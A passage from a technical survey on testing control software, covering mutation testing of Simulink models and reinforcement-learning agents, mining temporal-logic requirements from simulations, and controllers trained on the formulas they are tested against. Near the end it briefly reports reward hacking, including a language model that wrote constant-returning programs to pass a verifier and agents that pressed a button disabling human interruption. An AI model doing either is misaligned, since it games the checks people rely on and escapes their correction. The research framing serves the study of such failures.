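| Model | Tests | Mutants | Killed |
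|---|---|---|---|
| Summing component | 5 | 89 | 73 (82%) |
| Feedback controller | 21 | 324 | 133 (41%) |
| Heating controller | 1 | 46 | 44 (96%) |

The tests for the summing component covered every decision and condition in the model, but 16 mutants survived. For the feedback controller, the best single test killed 40% of the mutants, and the other 20 tests together added only about one percentage point. These tests reached only 70% of the model's decisions, which probably explains some of the survivors.

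Running 21 tests on each of 324 mutants took 3.6 hours, or about 1.9 s per simulation. A job of that size can run overnight, but a falsification campaign needs far more than 21 simulations per mutant. At the same speed, giving each mutant the 1,500 simulations that the ARCH competition allows would take about 11 days.

Engineers' time may be the tighter limit, because they had to identify by hand which of the pilot's 209 survivors were equivalent. Most of the equivalent ones came from three kinds of change. One kind switches a block from element-by-element to matrix multiplication, which makes no difference when the multiplier is a single number. A simple filter for such cases worked better than general methods. Kavak and colleagues also tried comparing each survivor with the original on a large set of generated inputs, but this took too many simulations on large models.

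Linking mutants back to requirements proved difficult, because companies keep requirements in many formats, from specialized databases to Word files. The prototype handles one format and shows which requirement's tests killed a mutant, so engineers can see which requirements need more tests.

### Mutating a learned controller

Mutation testing assumes that programmers mostly make small mistakes in code. In a neural network, no line of code corresponds to "brake when the gap is below 20 m". Testers can still insert faults in the sensors and actuators around the network, as in any Simulink model, but to change the learned behaviour they have to alter the trained network or the way it learns.

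Earlier researchers removed neurons from a trained network's input or output layer, which takes little compute, or disturbed the observations and rewards a network received during training. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, object that such changes aren't based on the mistakes developers actually make. From 2,787 posts on developer sites, they collected faults in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They derived 15 kinds of mutation from these faults and implemented eight. One shortens the training, and another changes the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They did not implement changes to the reward function, such as giving rewards less often, because these need separate code for each task.

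Retraining creates a problem that ordinary mutants don't have. Two networks can behave differently just because their training started from different random seeds, even if nobody inserted a fault. μPRL therefore works statistically:

1. Train ten original agents with different random seeds, and ten mutants with the same seeds.
2. Run each original and its paired mutant on the test scenarios, and count successes and failures.
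3. Count the pair as killed if the mutant fails more often and Fisher's exact test gives $p < 0.05$. Discard pairs in which the original fails more often.
4. Count the mutant as killed if at least half of the remaining pairs are killed.

The score is the average share of pairs killed. It leaves out mutants that were indistinguishable from the original even in the training scenarios, and mutants that fail almost everywhere. Thomas and colleagues compared easy tests, in which the original agent was comfortably in control, with hard ones chosen by a network that predicts failures. DQN, PPO, SAC and TQC are training algorithms.

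| Task | Algorithm | Score of easy tests | Score of hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | DQN | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | PPO | 45% | 55% |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 8% | 73% |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 31% | 77% |
| Parking a car | SAC | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car | TQC | 3% | 53% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0% | 17% |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 5% | 10% |

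On the parking task, easy tests detected none of the agents with shortened training, while hard tests detected 80% of those trained with SAC and 30% of those trained with TQC. On the humanoid, even the hard tests missed most mutants. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) likewise found that modified environments exposed mutants that the training environments did not. It also found that the results depend on the definition of a kill.

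These studies evaluated agents by task success or reward, not by STL formulas. The 2025 signal-feature study used STL formulas on models with neural controllers, but inserted its faults in the diagram around the controllers. None of this work measured whether a set of STL requirements would detect a controller that had learned the wrong behaviour because of a training fault.

A natural start would be to count violations of the formula instead of failures in the procedure above, but two of its rules would need to change. Fisher's test requires too large a difference for a safety requirement. If the original never violates the formula in 50 runs and the mutant violates it in five, the two-sided test gives $p = 0.056$, and the pair doesn't count as killed. μPRL also discards pairs in which the mutant does better than the original, but those pairs could reveal missing requirements. For example,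 a braking controller retrained with a faulty reward might violate the braking rule less often than the original because it has learned to stand still.

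## Mining requirements from simulations

Engineers may know that a car should brake soon after the gap closes but not whether "soon" should mean 0.5 s or 1 s. They can use requirement mining to look for the missing number in simulations of the system. Jin, Donzé and colleagues report in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013) that requirements in industry are often as vague as "better fuel-efficiency", and that old controller code may come with no formal requirements.

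Mining starts from a template in parametric STL, which Asarin and colleagues introduced in 2011. A template is an STL formula with letters in place of some of its numbers. A scale parameter stands for a threshold on a signal, and a time parameter stands for one end of a time window. For the braking rule, the template could be:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{gap} < 20 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,\tau]}\,(\text{brake} > 0.5)\big)$$

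Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the rule used so far.

### The mining loop

Jin and colleagues' method alternates between fitting the parameters and falsifying the result:

1. Find the tightest parameter values for which every trace collected so far satisfies the formula.
2. Run a falsification campaign against that formula.
3. If the campaign finds a counterexample, add its trace to the collection and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and return the formula.

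If the parameter values did not have to be the "tightest", the program could return useless formulas, such as one that forbids a car from exceeding 500 mph. Choosing the values with the highest robustness would make this worse, because a looser limit leaves a larger margin. The program therefore searches for values at which tightening a parameter by a small amount $\delta$ would make some trace violate the formula.

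Suppose the engineers mine the longest braking delay to a precision of 0.01 s, starting from one run in which the vehicle ahead slows gently.

| Round | Slowest response in the traces so far | Fitted $\tau$ | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 s | 0.31 s | A run with a response after 0.556 s |
| 2 | 0.556 s | 0.56 s | A run with a response after 0.823 s |
| 3 | 0.823 s | 0.83 s | No violation in 1,500 simulations |

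The mined formula allows the controller 0.83 s to respond. One trace contains a response that took 0.823 s, so this limit is at most 0.007 s above the controller's slowest response. The limit could still be far too short to cover the slowest response, since the controller might need 1.4 s in some situation that the search never produced.

The starting run has to exercise the rule. If the gap stays above 20 m, the run satisfies the formula for every $\tau$, even zero. The fitting program then finds no value of $\tau$ for which the run violates the formula, and warns that its answer may not be tight. A mistyped distance in the template could cause the same warning.

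### Why the fit is cheap

A template is monotonic in a parameter if raising the parameter can only make the formula easier to satisfy, or can only make it harder. The braking template is monotonic in $\tau$, because a controller that responds within 0.5 s also responds within 0.6 s. For any set of traces, the verdict therefore changes at a single value of $\tau$, which a binary search can find. If that value lies between 0 and 2 s, the program checks 1 s, then 0.5 s or 1.5 s, and so on. Eight checks narrow the range to less than 0.01 s, and none needs a new simulation.

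The reduction in checks grows with the number of parameters. Four parameters with 100 candidate values each have 100 million combinations, but a binary search on one parameter at a time needs about 28 checks, plus a few at the ends of the ranges.

Some templates are not monotonic. One of Jin and colleagues' examples requires a gear change between $s$ and $s+5$ seconds. A change at 10 s satisfies it for $s = 7$ but not for $s = 2$ or $s = 12$, so a binary search could miss the valid values. They prove that no algorithm can decide for every template whether it is monotonic. In practice, they use a solver to check whether any signal could satisfy the template at one value and violate it at a larger one. If the solver proves that none can, raising the parameter never makes the formula harder to satisfy. The solver took about 0.1 s on each of four small templates.

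### Templates with several parameters

When a template has two unknown numbers, there is often no single tightest pair of values. One example is the template "speed stays below $\pi$ for the first $\tau$ seconds", applied to the automatic transmission model. The car in that model needs about 12.3 s to reach 100 mph and can reach about 155.5 mph, so "below 100 mph for the first 12.2 s" and "below 156 mph for the whole run" are both tight. The tight pairs form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front, along which an engineer can tighten one number only by loosening the other.

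Jin and colleagues' program returns one point on the curve, and the parameter it tightens first determines which point. In a longer journal version, also called *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015) mined the settling behaviour of an air-fuel controller in both orders. When they tightened the permitted error first, the ratio settled to within 0.005 of its reference after 1.405 s, whereas tightening the time first made it settle after 1.244 s, but only to within 0.0075.

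Some templates with two parameters involve no trade-off. The template "speed below $\pi_1$ and engine speed below $\pi_2$" has one tightest pair of values, about 155.5 mph and 4857 rpm, because each limit depends only on its own signal.

### Where the loop stops

The loop ends when the falsification tool fails to find a counterexample, so a weak search produces a formula that is too strict. For example, in the journal version, Jin and colleagues mined the shortest time that the transmission stays in second gear after shifting into it. Their search started from random inputs and improved each one with the Nelder-Mead method, a local optimizer.

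| Random starting inputs | Simulations | Mined minimum time in second gear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.1367 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.0586 s |

The loop stopped normally in all three cases, but the first answer is about 18 times the last. The robustness of gear formulas is flat, so it gave the optimizer little guidance. Even the last answer, 0.0586 s, may be too long.

Another template concerned the lowest engine speed at which the car can reach 100 mph. In 2013, Jin and colleagues reported that the car could do this in 50 s while staying below 3278 rpm. According to one of the mined formulas in the 2015 paper, the car cannot do so in 49.9 s while staying below 3682 rpm. If the model was the same, that formula is almost certainly false.

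Jin and colleagues accept that the search is incomplete, but argue that a formula is probably close to the strongest true one if extensive simulation does not falsify it. The results for second gear support this only if "extensive" means more than a few hundred simulations.

### A diesel engine that did not settle

The best evidence that mining is useful in industry comes from an experimental controller for a diesel engine's air supply. The Simulink model had more than 4,000 blocks, with fuel injection rate and engine speed as inputs and intake manifold pressure as the output. Jin and colleagues held the engine speed constant and applied a step change to the fuel injection rate.

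They first mined the highest pressure after the step. The falsification tool refuted seven candidate formulas and failed to refute the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. They then turned to how quickly the pressure settles, with $x$ for the difference between the pressure and its reference value:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[\tau,\infty)}\,(|x| < \pi)$$

The designers wanted the shortest settling time $\tau$ for which the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the fitted $\tau$ was almost at the end of the simulation and the error was still too large. The pressure never settled; in the trace, it swung back and forth by more than the tolerance.

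The designers had not expected the oscillation and confirmed that it was a real bug. Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table, which stores precomputed values of the control law. The template covered only the time at which the pressure settles. To find the oscillation by ordinary falsification, someone would have had to anticipate it and write a formula for it, including its size, frequency and starting time.

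The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model to about 3,000 blocks. Jin and colleagues mined the settling time again, using more than 100,000 simulations over nine hours, and the worst run they found no longer oscillated.

### Searching over inputs and parameters together

Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, replace the loop with a single optimization. Take the template "engine speed stays at or below 4500 rpm for the first $\theta$ seconds", which gets harder to satisfy as $\theta$ grows. They look for the smallest $\theta$ that some run violates. With $u$ for the input and $\rho$ for the robustness of the resulting run, the search solves:

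$$\min_{\theta,\,u}\;\; \theta + \begin{cases} \gamma + \rho & \text{if } \rho \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the largest allowed value of $\theta$. A combination that satisfies the formula therefore always has an objective value at least as high as one that violates it. The search lowers the robustness of runs until it finds a violation, then lowers $\theta$. In this example, after 500 simulations, the search found that the engine can exceed 4500 rpm within 2.45 s. A grid of 3,000 simulations had given an estimate of about 2.8 s.

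Hoxha and colleagues stress that their method returns parameters with a run that violates the formula, whereas the loop returns parameters for which it found no violation. The difference is small if the loop's answer is tight, because the loop has then also found a violation just below the returned value. In the braking example, it finds a violation at 0.82 s and returns 0.83 s.

They also ran both methods on a detailed engine model with 56 state variables, to mine limits on vehicle speed and engine speed:

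| Method | Mined limits | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single optimization | 137.1 mph, 4870 rpm | 1,000 | 5.6 hours |
| Mining loop | 149.8 mph, 4883 rpm | 2,386 | 13.9 hours |

Hoxha and colleagues say the quality of the answers can't be compared because the guarantees differ. But if the loop's answer is tight, some run came close to 149.8 mph, so the faster method's answer was well below the car's top speed.

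The results of Hoxha and colleagues' method also depend on the search budget. Ford had published a powertrain model and asked whether it could shift from second gear to first and back. After about 300 simulations, the shortest time found between entering first gear and returning to second was 0.43 s. With 1,000 simulations, it was 0.1 s.

Active mining tries to get more from each simulation. Chen, Sabato and Kong (2018), in *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep the loop but use a Gaussian process to choose inputs in the falsification step. At each step, the program picks the input $x$ with the highest value of:

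$$m(x) + \sqrt{\eta(x)\,\beta}\;\sigma(x)$$

Here $m$ is the predicted payoff, which is high where predicted robustness is low, and $\sigma$ is the prediction's uncertainty. The parameter $\beta$ weights the uncertainty, and $\eta$ runs from 0 for the least promising input to 1 for the most promising. The search therefore explores uncertain inputs mainly where the predicted payoff is high.

| Template for the automatic transmission | Simulations with Nelder-Mead | Simulations with active mining |
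|---|---|---|
| Highest speed and engine speed | 380 | 255 |
| Time and engine speed needed to reach 100 mph | 340 | 179 |
| Shortest time in second gear | 1,246 | 940 |

These averages over 20 trials amount to savings of 33%, 47% and 25%, but the comparison is biased towards active mining. Chen and colleagues first tuned a scaling factor on the first template. With the worst of the five settings they tried, active mining needed 393 simulations, more than Nelder-Mead. Active mining also gave a lower average limit on engine speed, 4849 rpm against Nelder-Mead's 4857, which is the true maximum according to Jin and colleagues. Some of the saving may therefore come from stopping too early.

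### Learning the formula from labelled traces

A template fixes everything in a formula except its numbers. Other methods also learn the structure from labelled traces. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) defines the aim as learning an STL formula from signals labelled 1 for desired behaviour and −1 for the opposite. Neider and Roy (2025) note in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that most work on STL restricts the structure or learns only time intervals, and that only a handful of methods learn formulas of arbitrary structure.

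One approach builds a decision tree in which each branching point tests a simple formula, such as "the gap falls below 5 m at some point", and sends the trace left or right. The tests along the paths that end in "good" combine into one larger formula. *21 STL Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows the approach on ship movements and on recordings of regular and irregular breathing.

A formula can separate the examples perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose engineers label six braking runs, and the car happened to exceed 25 m/s in all three crashes and stay below it in all three safe runs. "Speed stays below 25 m/s" then fits the labels just as well as "the gap stays above 1 m". Choosing the shorter formula doesn't help, since both have one comparison. Only further examples, such as a slow crash, can rule out the wrong one.

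Engineers can also use a requirement to label inputs by whether the system's outputs satisfy it. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, look for a formula that describes the inputs labelled as satisfying the requirement. For the braking controller, this might be "the vehicle ahead never slows by more than 3 m/s²". If real drivers brake harder than that, the engineers have found a problem without guessing the assumption first.

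Learned controllers often act in environments with some randomness, where even a good controller sometimes fails. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore learn formulas about probabilities. They start from desirable and undesirable strategies, including strategies that agents learned by reinforcement learning. Their program lists LTL formulas in order of size, computes the probability that each strategy satisfies them, and looks for a threshold that separates the two groups. If no single formula does, it combines several. In one illustration, an agent has to fetch coffee across a slippery floor:

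$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathbf{F}(\text{coffee} \land \mathbf{F}\,\text{office})\big] \;\land\; \mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.9}\big[\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{decoration}\big]$$

The agent has a probability of at least 0.9 of getting coffee and then reaching the office, and a probability of at least 0.9 of never bumping into the decoration. Roy and colleagues report that the program found concise formulas for both the learned strategies and variants of a communication protocol. The program needs a finite model of each strategy in its environment, which engineers do not have for a neural network that controls a car with continuous speeds and distances.

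Two papers use richer logics. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) learns timed formulas from good and bad traces by reducing the problem to an easier one without time. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) learns formulas that also describe how variables change, and tests them by automatically building game-playing controllers from them. With at most 20 examples, these controllers won every game on configurations not used in mining. This is a stronger test than fitting the labels, because a formula that omits something important would probably produce a controller that loses. The test works well for games, which have a clear winner, but a braking system has no such simple score.

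### The circularity objection

A formula mined from unlabelled runs describes what the system does, which may not be what it should do. If the slowest braking response is 0.83 s because of a training fault, the mined formula makes that fault a requirement. Testing the same controller against the formula then proves nothing about the controller's quality, because the mining loop stopped when it could not find a violation. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues raised this objection in a talk on *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, asking whether engineers aren't supposed to check the design against the requirements. They pointed out that design doesn't always proceed in that order, and that engineers still have to identify performance requirements for a controller.

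Hoxha and colleagues suggest that when a design can't be changed, its guarantees should be updated to match what it does. This is reasonable if someone decides that the weaker guarantee is acceptable, but that decision needs support from outside the system, because a formula mined from simulations only describes how the system behaved in them.

Expert review is the most direct remedy, and the diesel engine case is the main evidence for it. The designers could recognize the fault because they had a tolerance of 10% in mind. However, Siu and colleagues' participants averaged 45% when judging whether specifications were adequate, which is a reason for caution. A single number with a trace attached is probably easier to judge than a whole formula, but Jin and colleagues did not measure how reliably engineers judge such numbers.

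Reviewers also see only the quantities included in the template. The controller that taps the brake while rolling into the vehicle ahead never waits longer than 0.4 s between taps. Mining its braking delay would give about 0.4 s, half the delay of the sound controller in the worked example, and a reviewer would approve that number. Mining the smallest gap between the vehicles would give zero and reveal the crash. Engineers should therefore also mine the outcomes they care about, including those that no existing requirement covers.

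Comparing versions is another way to avoid the circle. If engineers mine a delay of 0.83 s from one version of a learned controller and the retrained version takes 1.2 s, they know something has changed, whether or not 0.83 s was good enough. Jin and colleagues propose using formulas mined from one version of a model to check others, such as checking production code against a research prototype. Their second study of the diesel engine is only partial evidence for this use, because they mined a new formula from the new model instead of testing the model against an old one. Such a comparison can raise false alarms. If the first search missed the controller's slowest response, the new version may violate the formula without being any slower. Running the violating input on the old version would show whether it responds just as slowly.

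Engineers could also mine a formula from a controller they already trust, such as a conventional one with years of safe use, and test the learned controller against it. This avoids circularity because the formula and the controller under test come from different systems. The proposal to compare a prototype with production code is similar, but Jin and colleagues' case studies did not try it with a trusted controller and a learned replacement. The formula would inherit any faults of the old controller. It could also reject harmless differences, such as a learned controller that starts braking a tenth of a second later but stops in a shorter distance.

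Finally, engineers can treat a surprising parameter as a possible bug report and not use the formula as a requirement at all. The diesel fault is again the best example. Xu, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Guided Temporal Logic Inference with Prior Knowledge*, give a way to measure surprise. If people expected a formula to hold in a share $q$ of traces and it holds in a share $p$, its information gain for traces of length $L$ is:

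$$\frac{1}{L}\left(p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right)$$

Suppose engineers expected the controller to take more than 0.8 s to brake in 10% of runs, and it does so in 90%. The part in brackets is then 1.76. If they expected a formula to hold in 95% of runs and it holds in 97%, the value is only 0.005. Ranking mined formulas by this value would put the slow braking at the top of a reviewer's list. The ranking depends on the engineers' expectations, which Xu and colleagues represent as a probability for every possible trace. Few engineers could specify those probabilities for a car in traffic, but a rough range for each parameter, set before mining starts, would serve much the same purpose.

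## Controllers trained on the formula they are tested against

A formula mined from a controller's own runs is weak evidence about that controller. A similar circle arises when engineers write the formula first, train the controller on it and then test the controller against it. Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, train networks to steer a vehicle past obstacles. With $W$ for a network's weights, $\rho$ for robustness and $g$ for a running cost on states and commands, the training program solves:

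$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\rho(x_{0:T}) + \gamma \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g(x_k,u_k)\Big]$$

Training looks for the weights that give the highest average robustness over random starting points and obstacles, after subtracting the cost. A falsification tool would search for a situation in which the same robustness is negative. If some unintended behaviour has high robustness, training favours it and the tool would not report it.

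A controller trained on the braking rule's robustness would have a large incentive to keep its distance, because it would earn 40 for staying at least 60 m back but only 0.3 for braking well at 15 m. If it learns to stay far enough back, a later campaign with the same formula finds no violations, even though the network may never have learned to brake at short range.

Averaging the score causes another problem, which *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) points out. Suppose one controller scores 0.3 in every run, while another scores −0.5 in nine runs out of ten and 40 in the tenth. The second has the higher average, 3.55, but its negative scores are violations, so falsification would expose it almost at once. The paper avoids this problem by training the controller to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula instead of the average score. This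 removes the bonus for satisfying the rule by a wide margin, but a run that never triggers the rule still gets the same reward as a run with good braking.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, often by optimizing the objective exactly as written. A language model that wrote programs from formal contracts did this in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). It earned reward whenever a verifier accepted its program, and it learned to write programs that returned constants to satisfy weak contracts. The problem is older than this kind of training. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) shows that a tool that builds a system directly from a specification can satisfy the specification with a system that ignores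 some of the signals.

### Two paths that satisfy the same formula

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measures whether a trained controller exercised a given clause of its formula. The main example is FrozenLake, a standard benchmark in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes. Bacchiani labels one square "act" and another "reset", and uses this formula, in a version of LTL for runs that end after a fixed number of steps:

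$$\mathbf{F}\,\text{goal} \;\land\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{hole} \;\land\; \mathbf{G}(\text{act} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{reset})$$

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the act square and later the reset square, and the other avoids the act square. Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward.

To tell the two paths apart, Bacchiani replaces "reset" with "false", which makes the reset impossible and turns the last clause into $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{act}$. The path that avoids the act square still satisfies the formula, so the reset clause made no difference to it. The other path now violates the formula.

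Conditional vacuity applies this test to all of a controller's successful runs. For a controller $\pi$, a formula $\varphi$ and a part $\psi$ with positive polarity, such as "reset", it is the share of successful runs that would still succeed if $\psi$ were impossible:

$$V_\psi(\pi) = \Pr\big(\tau \models \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \bot] \;\big|\; \tau \models \varphi\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is a run of the controller. The measure is undefined for a controller that never succeeds.

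A high conditional vacuity doesn't show whether the controller had an alternative, so Bacchiani adds two comparisons. The environmental floor is the lowest conditional vacuity that any controller can have while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability. In FrozenLake the floor is 0, because the path through both squares succeeds. The matched comparison is the controller's vacuity minus the average vacuity of other trained controllers with similar performance. Their probability of satisfying the formula must be within 0.02 of the controller's, and their task reward must differ from its reward by at most 5% of the reward range. A positive result, called excess, means that the controller is more vacuous than the matched controllers are on average.

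### How the reward affected avoidance

Bacchiani trained 50 FrozenLake controllers with each of three rewards, using a different random seed each time. The task reward does not depend on the formula. The sparse reward gives credit at the end of a run if the run satisfied the formula. The shaped reward also gives credit for progress towards satisfying it.

| Reward | Average excess vacuity | 95% interval | Controllers that avoided the act square |
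|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | −0.073 | −0.190 to 0.033 | 28 of 49 |
| Sparse | 0.237 | 0.145 to 0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |

The last column is a reconstruction. Nothing on this map is random, so a trained controller should follow a single path and have a vacuity of either 0 or 1. Bacchiani reports a positive excess for 44 of the sparse controllers, and the counts in the table reproduce all three averages to three decimal places. One task-only controller did not satisfy the formula, so it has no vacuity score.

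The sparse reward clearly increased avoidance, but the difference between the shaped and task-only controllers (48% against 57%) could easily be due to chance. Bacchiani repeated the experiment with larger and smaller rewards, other learning settings and a second learning algorithm, which makes it less likely that the results depend on one particular set-up.

Paths that avoid the act square and paths that successfully go through it earn the same full sparse reward. The learner may have settled on avoidance because it found such a path first. Early in training it moves partly at random, and it must also pass the reset square to earn the reward if it has gone through the act square. Bacchiani did not test this explanation.

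The second example is Taxi, in which a driver must pick up and drop off a passenger. In Bacchiani's version, a taxi that enters a maintenance-warning situation must also visit a maintenance location before the run ends. All the controllers, five for each reward, delivered the passenger and avoided the warning. They all satisfied the formula, but their runs did not show whether they would go for maintenance after a warning.

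Bacchiani puts Taxi among the cases in which the environment fixes a clause's role, but this category also includes cases in which every trained controller merely behaved alike. In OfficeWorld, a delivery task, the map has a free detour around the decorations that the agent must not touch, and every controller took it although nothing forced them to. Likewise, the fact that all 15 taxis avoided the warning doesn't prove that a successful taxi could never have triggered it.

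Using the formula as a reward also had benefits. In a task where the agent can press a button that disables human interruption, 47 of 50 task-only controllers pressed it, and none of the 100 controllers trained on the formula did. In two harder grid tasks, shaped training succeeded with all 39 seeds, while sparse and task-only training never produced a controller that satisfied the formula, even after a million or more practice runs.

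All these worlds are small and finite, and the learners store a value for each situation and action in a table. This lets Bacchiani compute the floor exactly. For a neural network that controls a car, engineers could estimate conditional vacuity from sampled runs, but they would have to approximate the floor and the matching. FrozenLake is the only task in the study where equally successful controllers differed in vacuity because of their reward.

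### Why weakening a clause and retraining may show nothing

An engineer might test whether a clause influenced training by weakening it, retraining the controller and comparing the two versions. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can be uninformative. Suppose a formula $\varphi_s$ entails a weaker formula $\varphi_w$, and some controller satisfies $\varphi_s$ with probability 1. That controller also satisfies $\varphi_w$ with probability 1, so it earns the maximum sparse reward under either formula.

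In FrozenLake, removing the reset clause leaves only the clauses about the goal and the holes. Both eight-move paths satisfy the formula with or without the reset clause, so they are optimal before and after the change. Retraining could therefore return the same controller even if the formula were the learner's only reward. It could also return a different controller because the learner settled on another equally good path, much as training with two different seeds can produce networks that a mutation test tells apart even when no fault has been inserted.

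The theorem also covers Bacchiani's shaped reward, which adds the change in a progress score $\Phi$ at each step. Over a run of $H$ steps, the additions cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t\big) = \Phi_H - \Phi_0$$

The starting score doesn't depend on the controller, and the final score depends only on whether the run satisfied the formula. The shaped reward therefore ranks controllers the same way the sparse reward does, although it changes how quickly the learner finds a good one. Other ways of rewarding progress may change the ranking.

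The theorem does not rule out formulas influencing training. Bacchiani also trained 50 controllers to reach the goal through the act square and 50 to reach it without entering that square. No run can satisfy both objectives, so the theorem doesn't apply. Every controller learned its own objective, and the squares that the two groups visited differed far more than random seeds could explain ($p = 0.0005$). This difference was expected, but it confirms that the measurement can detect an influence.

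Bacchiani then checked 173 published specifications, containing 4,526 subformula occurrences, to see how often weakening a clause would give a usable comparison. For 3,482 occurrences, weakening produced the same formula as weakening a different occurrence, so a change after retraining could not be traced to either one. The program flagged 1,297 occurrences, some of them among those 3,482, as necessary to the formula as a whole. Only 631 occurrences (14%) passed this syntactic screen. Bacchiani trained no controllers on these specifications, and a clause that passes the screen can still fall under the theorem.

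### Giving way at sea

The best evidence from continuous control concerns ships. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) trained neural controllers on STL versions of the international collision rules. A ship that has to give way and has been in an encounter for a minute must turn by at least 20° within the next 75 s and be off the collision course within 150 s. The reward includes a penalty for breaking this rule and a bonus for reaching the destination. It has no bonus for a correct turn, so a ship that stays out of encounters does as well on the rule's part of the reward as one that turns correctly.

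One group of controllers trained on random traffic, and three groups trained on traffic from a falsification tool, which kept searching for encounters the current controller would mishandle. The tool lowered input vacuity until the rule applied and then lowered output robustness. Müller and colleagues tested ten controllers from each group on 10,000 random scenarios.

| Average share of runs | Random training | Training with falsification |
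|---|---|---|
| The rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| The ship satisfied the rule | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| The ship satisfied the rule, counting only runs where it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| The ship reached its destination | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

The groups have almost the same overall pass rate, but when the rule applied, the controllers trained on random traffic broke it about twice as often as the others. The table also allows a rough estimate of conditional vacuity. The rule never applied in about 83% of the successful runs by controllers trained on random traffic, compared with 65–69% for the other groups.

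Müller and colleagues also tested the controllers on encounters that the falsification tool had produced. The controllers trained on random traffic satisfied the rule in 57.6% of these runs, but in only 35.9% of the runs where it applied. The other controllers satisfied it in at least 71.7% of the runs where it applied, but they had an advantage because the encounters came from the pools on which their groups had trained.

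The experiment shows that vacuous runs can hide a poor response. It does not show that training on the formula made the ships avoid encounters, because all four groups had the same penalty and there was no group without it for comparison. The groups' percentages for runs where the rule applied also cover different encounters, because a ship's own steering helps determine which encounters arise. The controllers trained with falsification complied better but reached their destinations much less often in random traffic.

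### Stalling, smoothing and rewards for responding

Some ways of exploiting a formula's score end in a violation, so testing can catch them. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of stalling. A system has two states, 0 and 1, and can move to either at every step. The formula requires it to reach state 1 eventually, with no deadline. Staying in state 0 for one more step never lowers the best achievable score, because state 1 remains one step away. A controller that picks any action with the best achievable score can therefore stay in state 0 forever. The paper prevents this with a countdown that makes the controller finish in the shortest time that still allows the best score. If the tested formula has a deadline, a single long enough run exposes the stalling.

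Smoothing creates another gap between the training score and the formula. The minimums and maximums in robustness change abruptly, so many training programs replace them with smooth approximations. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *Video2STL*, warn that a violated formula can then get a positive score. Suppose the braking controller has 1 s to exceed 0.5 and holds the brake at 0.4 for all ten samples in that second. Each sample misses by 0.1, so "eventually" has a robustness of −0.1. A common smooth maximum with a sharpness of 10 gives:

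$$\frac{1}{10}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{10} e^{10 \times (-0.1)} = -0.1 + \frac{\ln 10}{10} \approx 0.13$$

The training program would count this weak braking as a success. A monitor using exact robustness would report the violation, but a campaign that reused the smoothed score would miss it. Atasever and colleagues use a smooth version of robustness that always has the correct sign.

A formula that requires the object to reach its target eventually would accept a run even if the robot succeeds and then loses that success before the end. Across four object-handling tasks, their robots succeeded at some moment in 85.8% of attempts on average, but were still in a successful state at the end in only 67.0%. Robots trained on the simulator's own reward had a similar gap, 81.5% against 59.5%, so the choice of reward does not explain it.

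Minimums and maximums can also direct training at the wrong part of a formula. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) notes that if one part is on a different scale from the rest, the learner may optimize only that part. The same scale problem occurs in falsification, but in training it affects what the controller learns, not just where the optimizer searches.

Hand-written penalties have similar faults. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), one attempt at a traffic-rule reward made the car stop too early. With lower thresholds, the car learned to break the rules without incurring the penalty. The final reward penalizes an unnecessary stop as heavily as it rewards a correct one.

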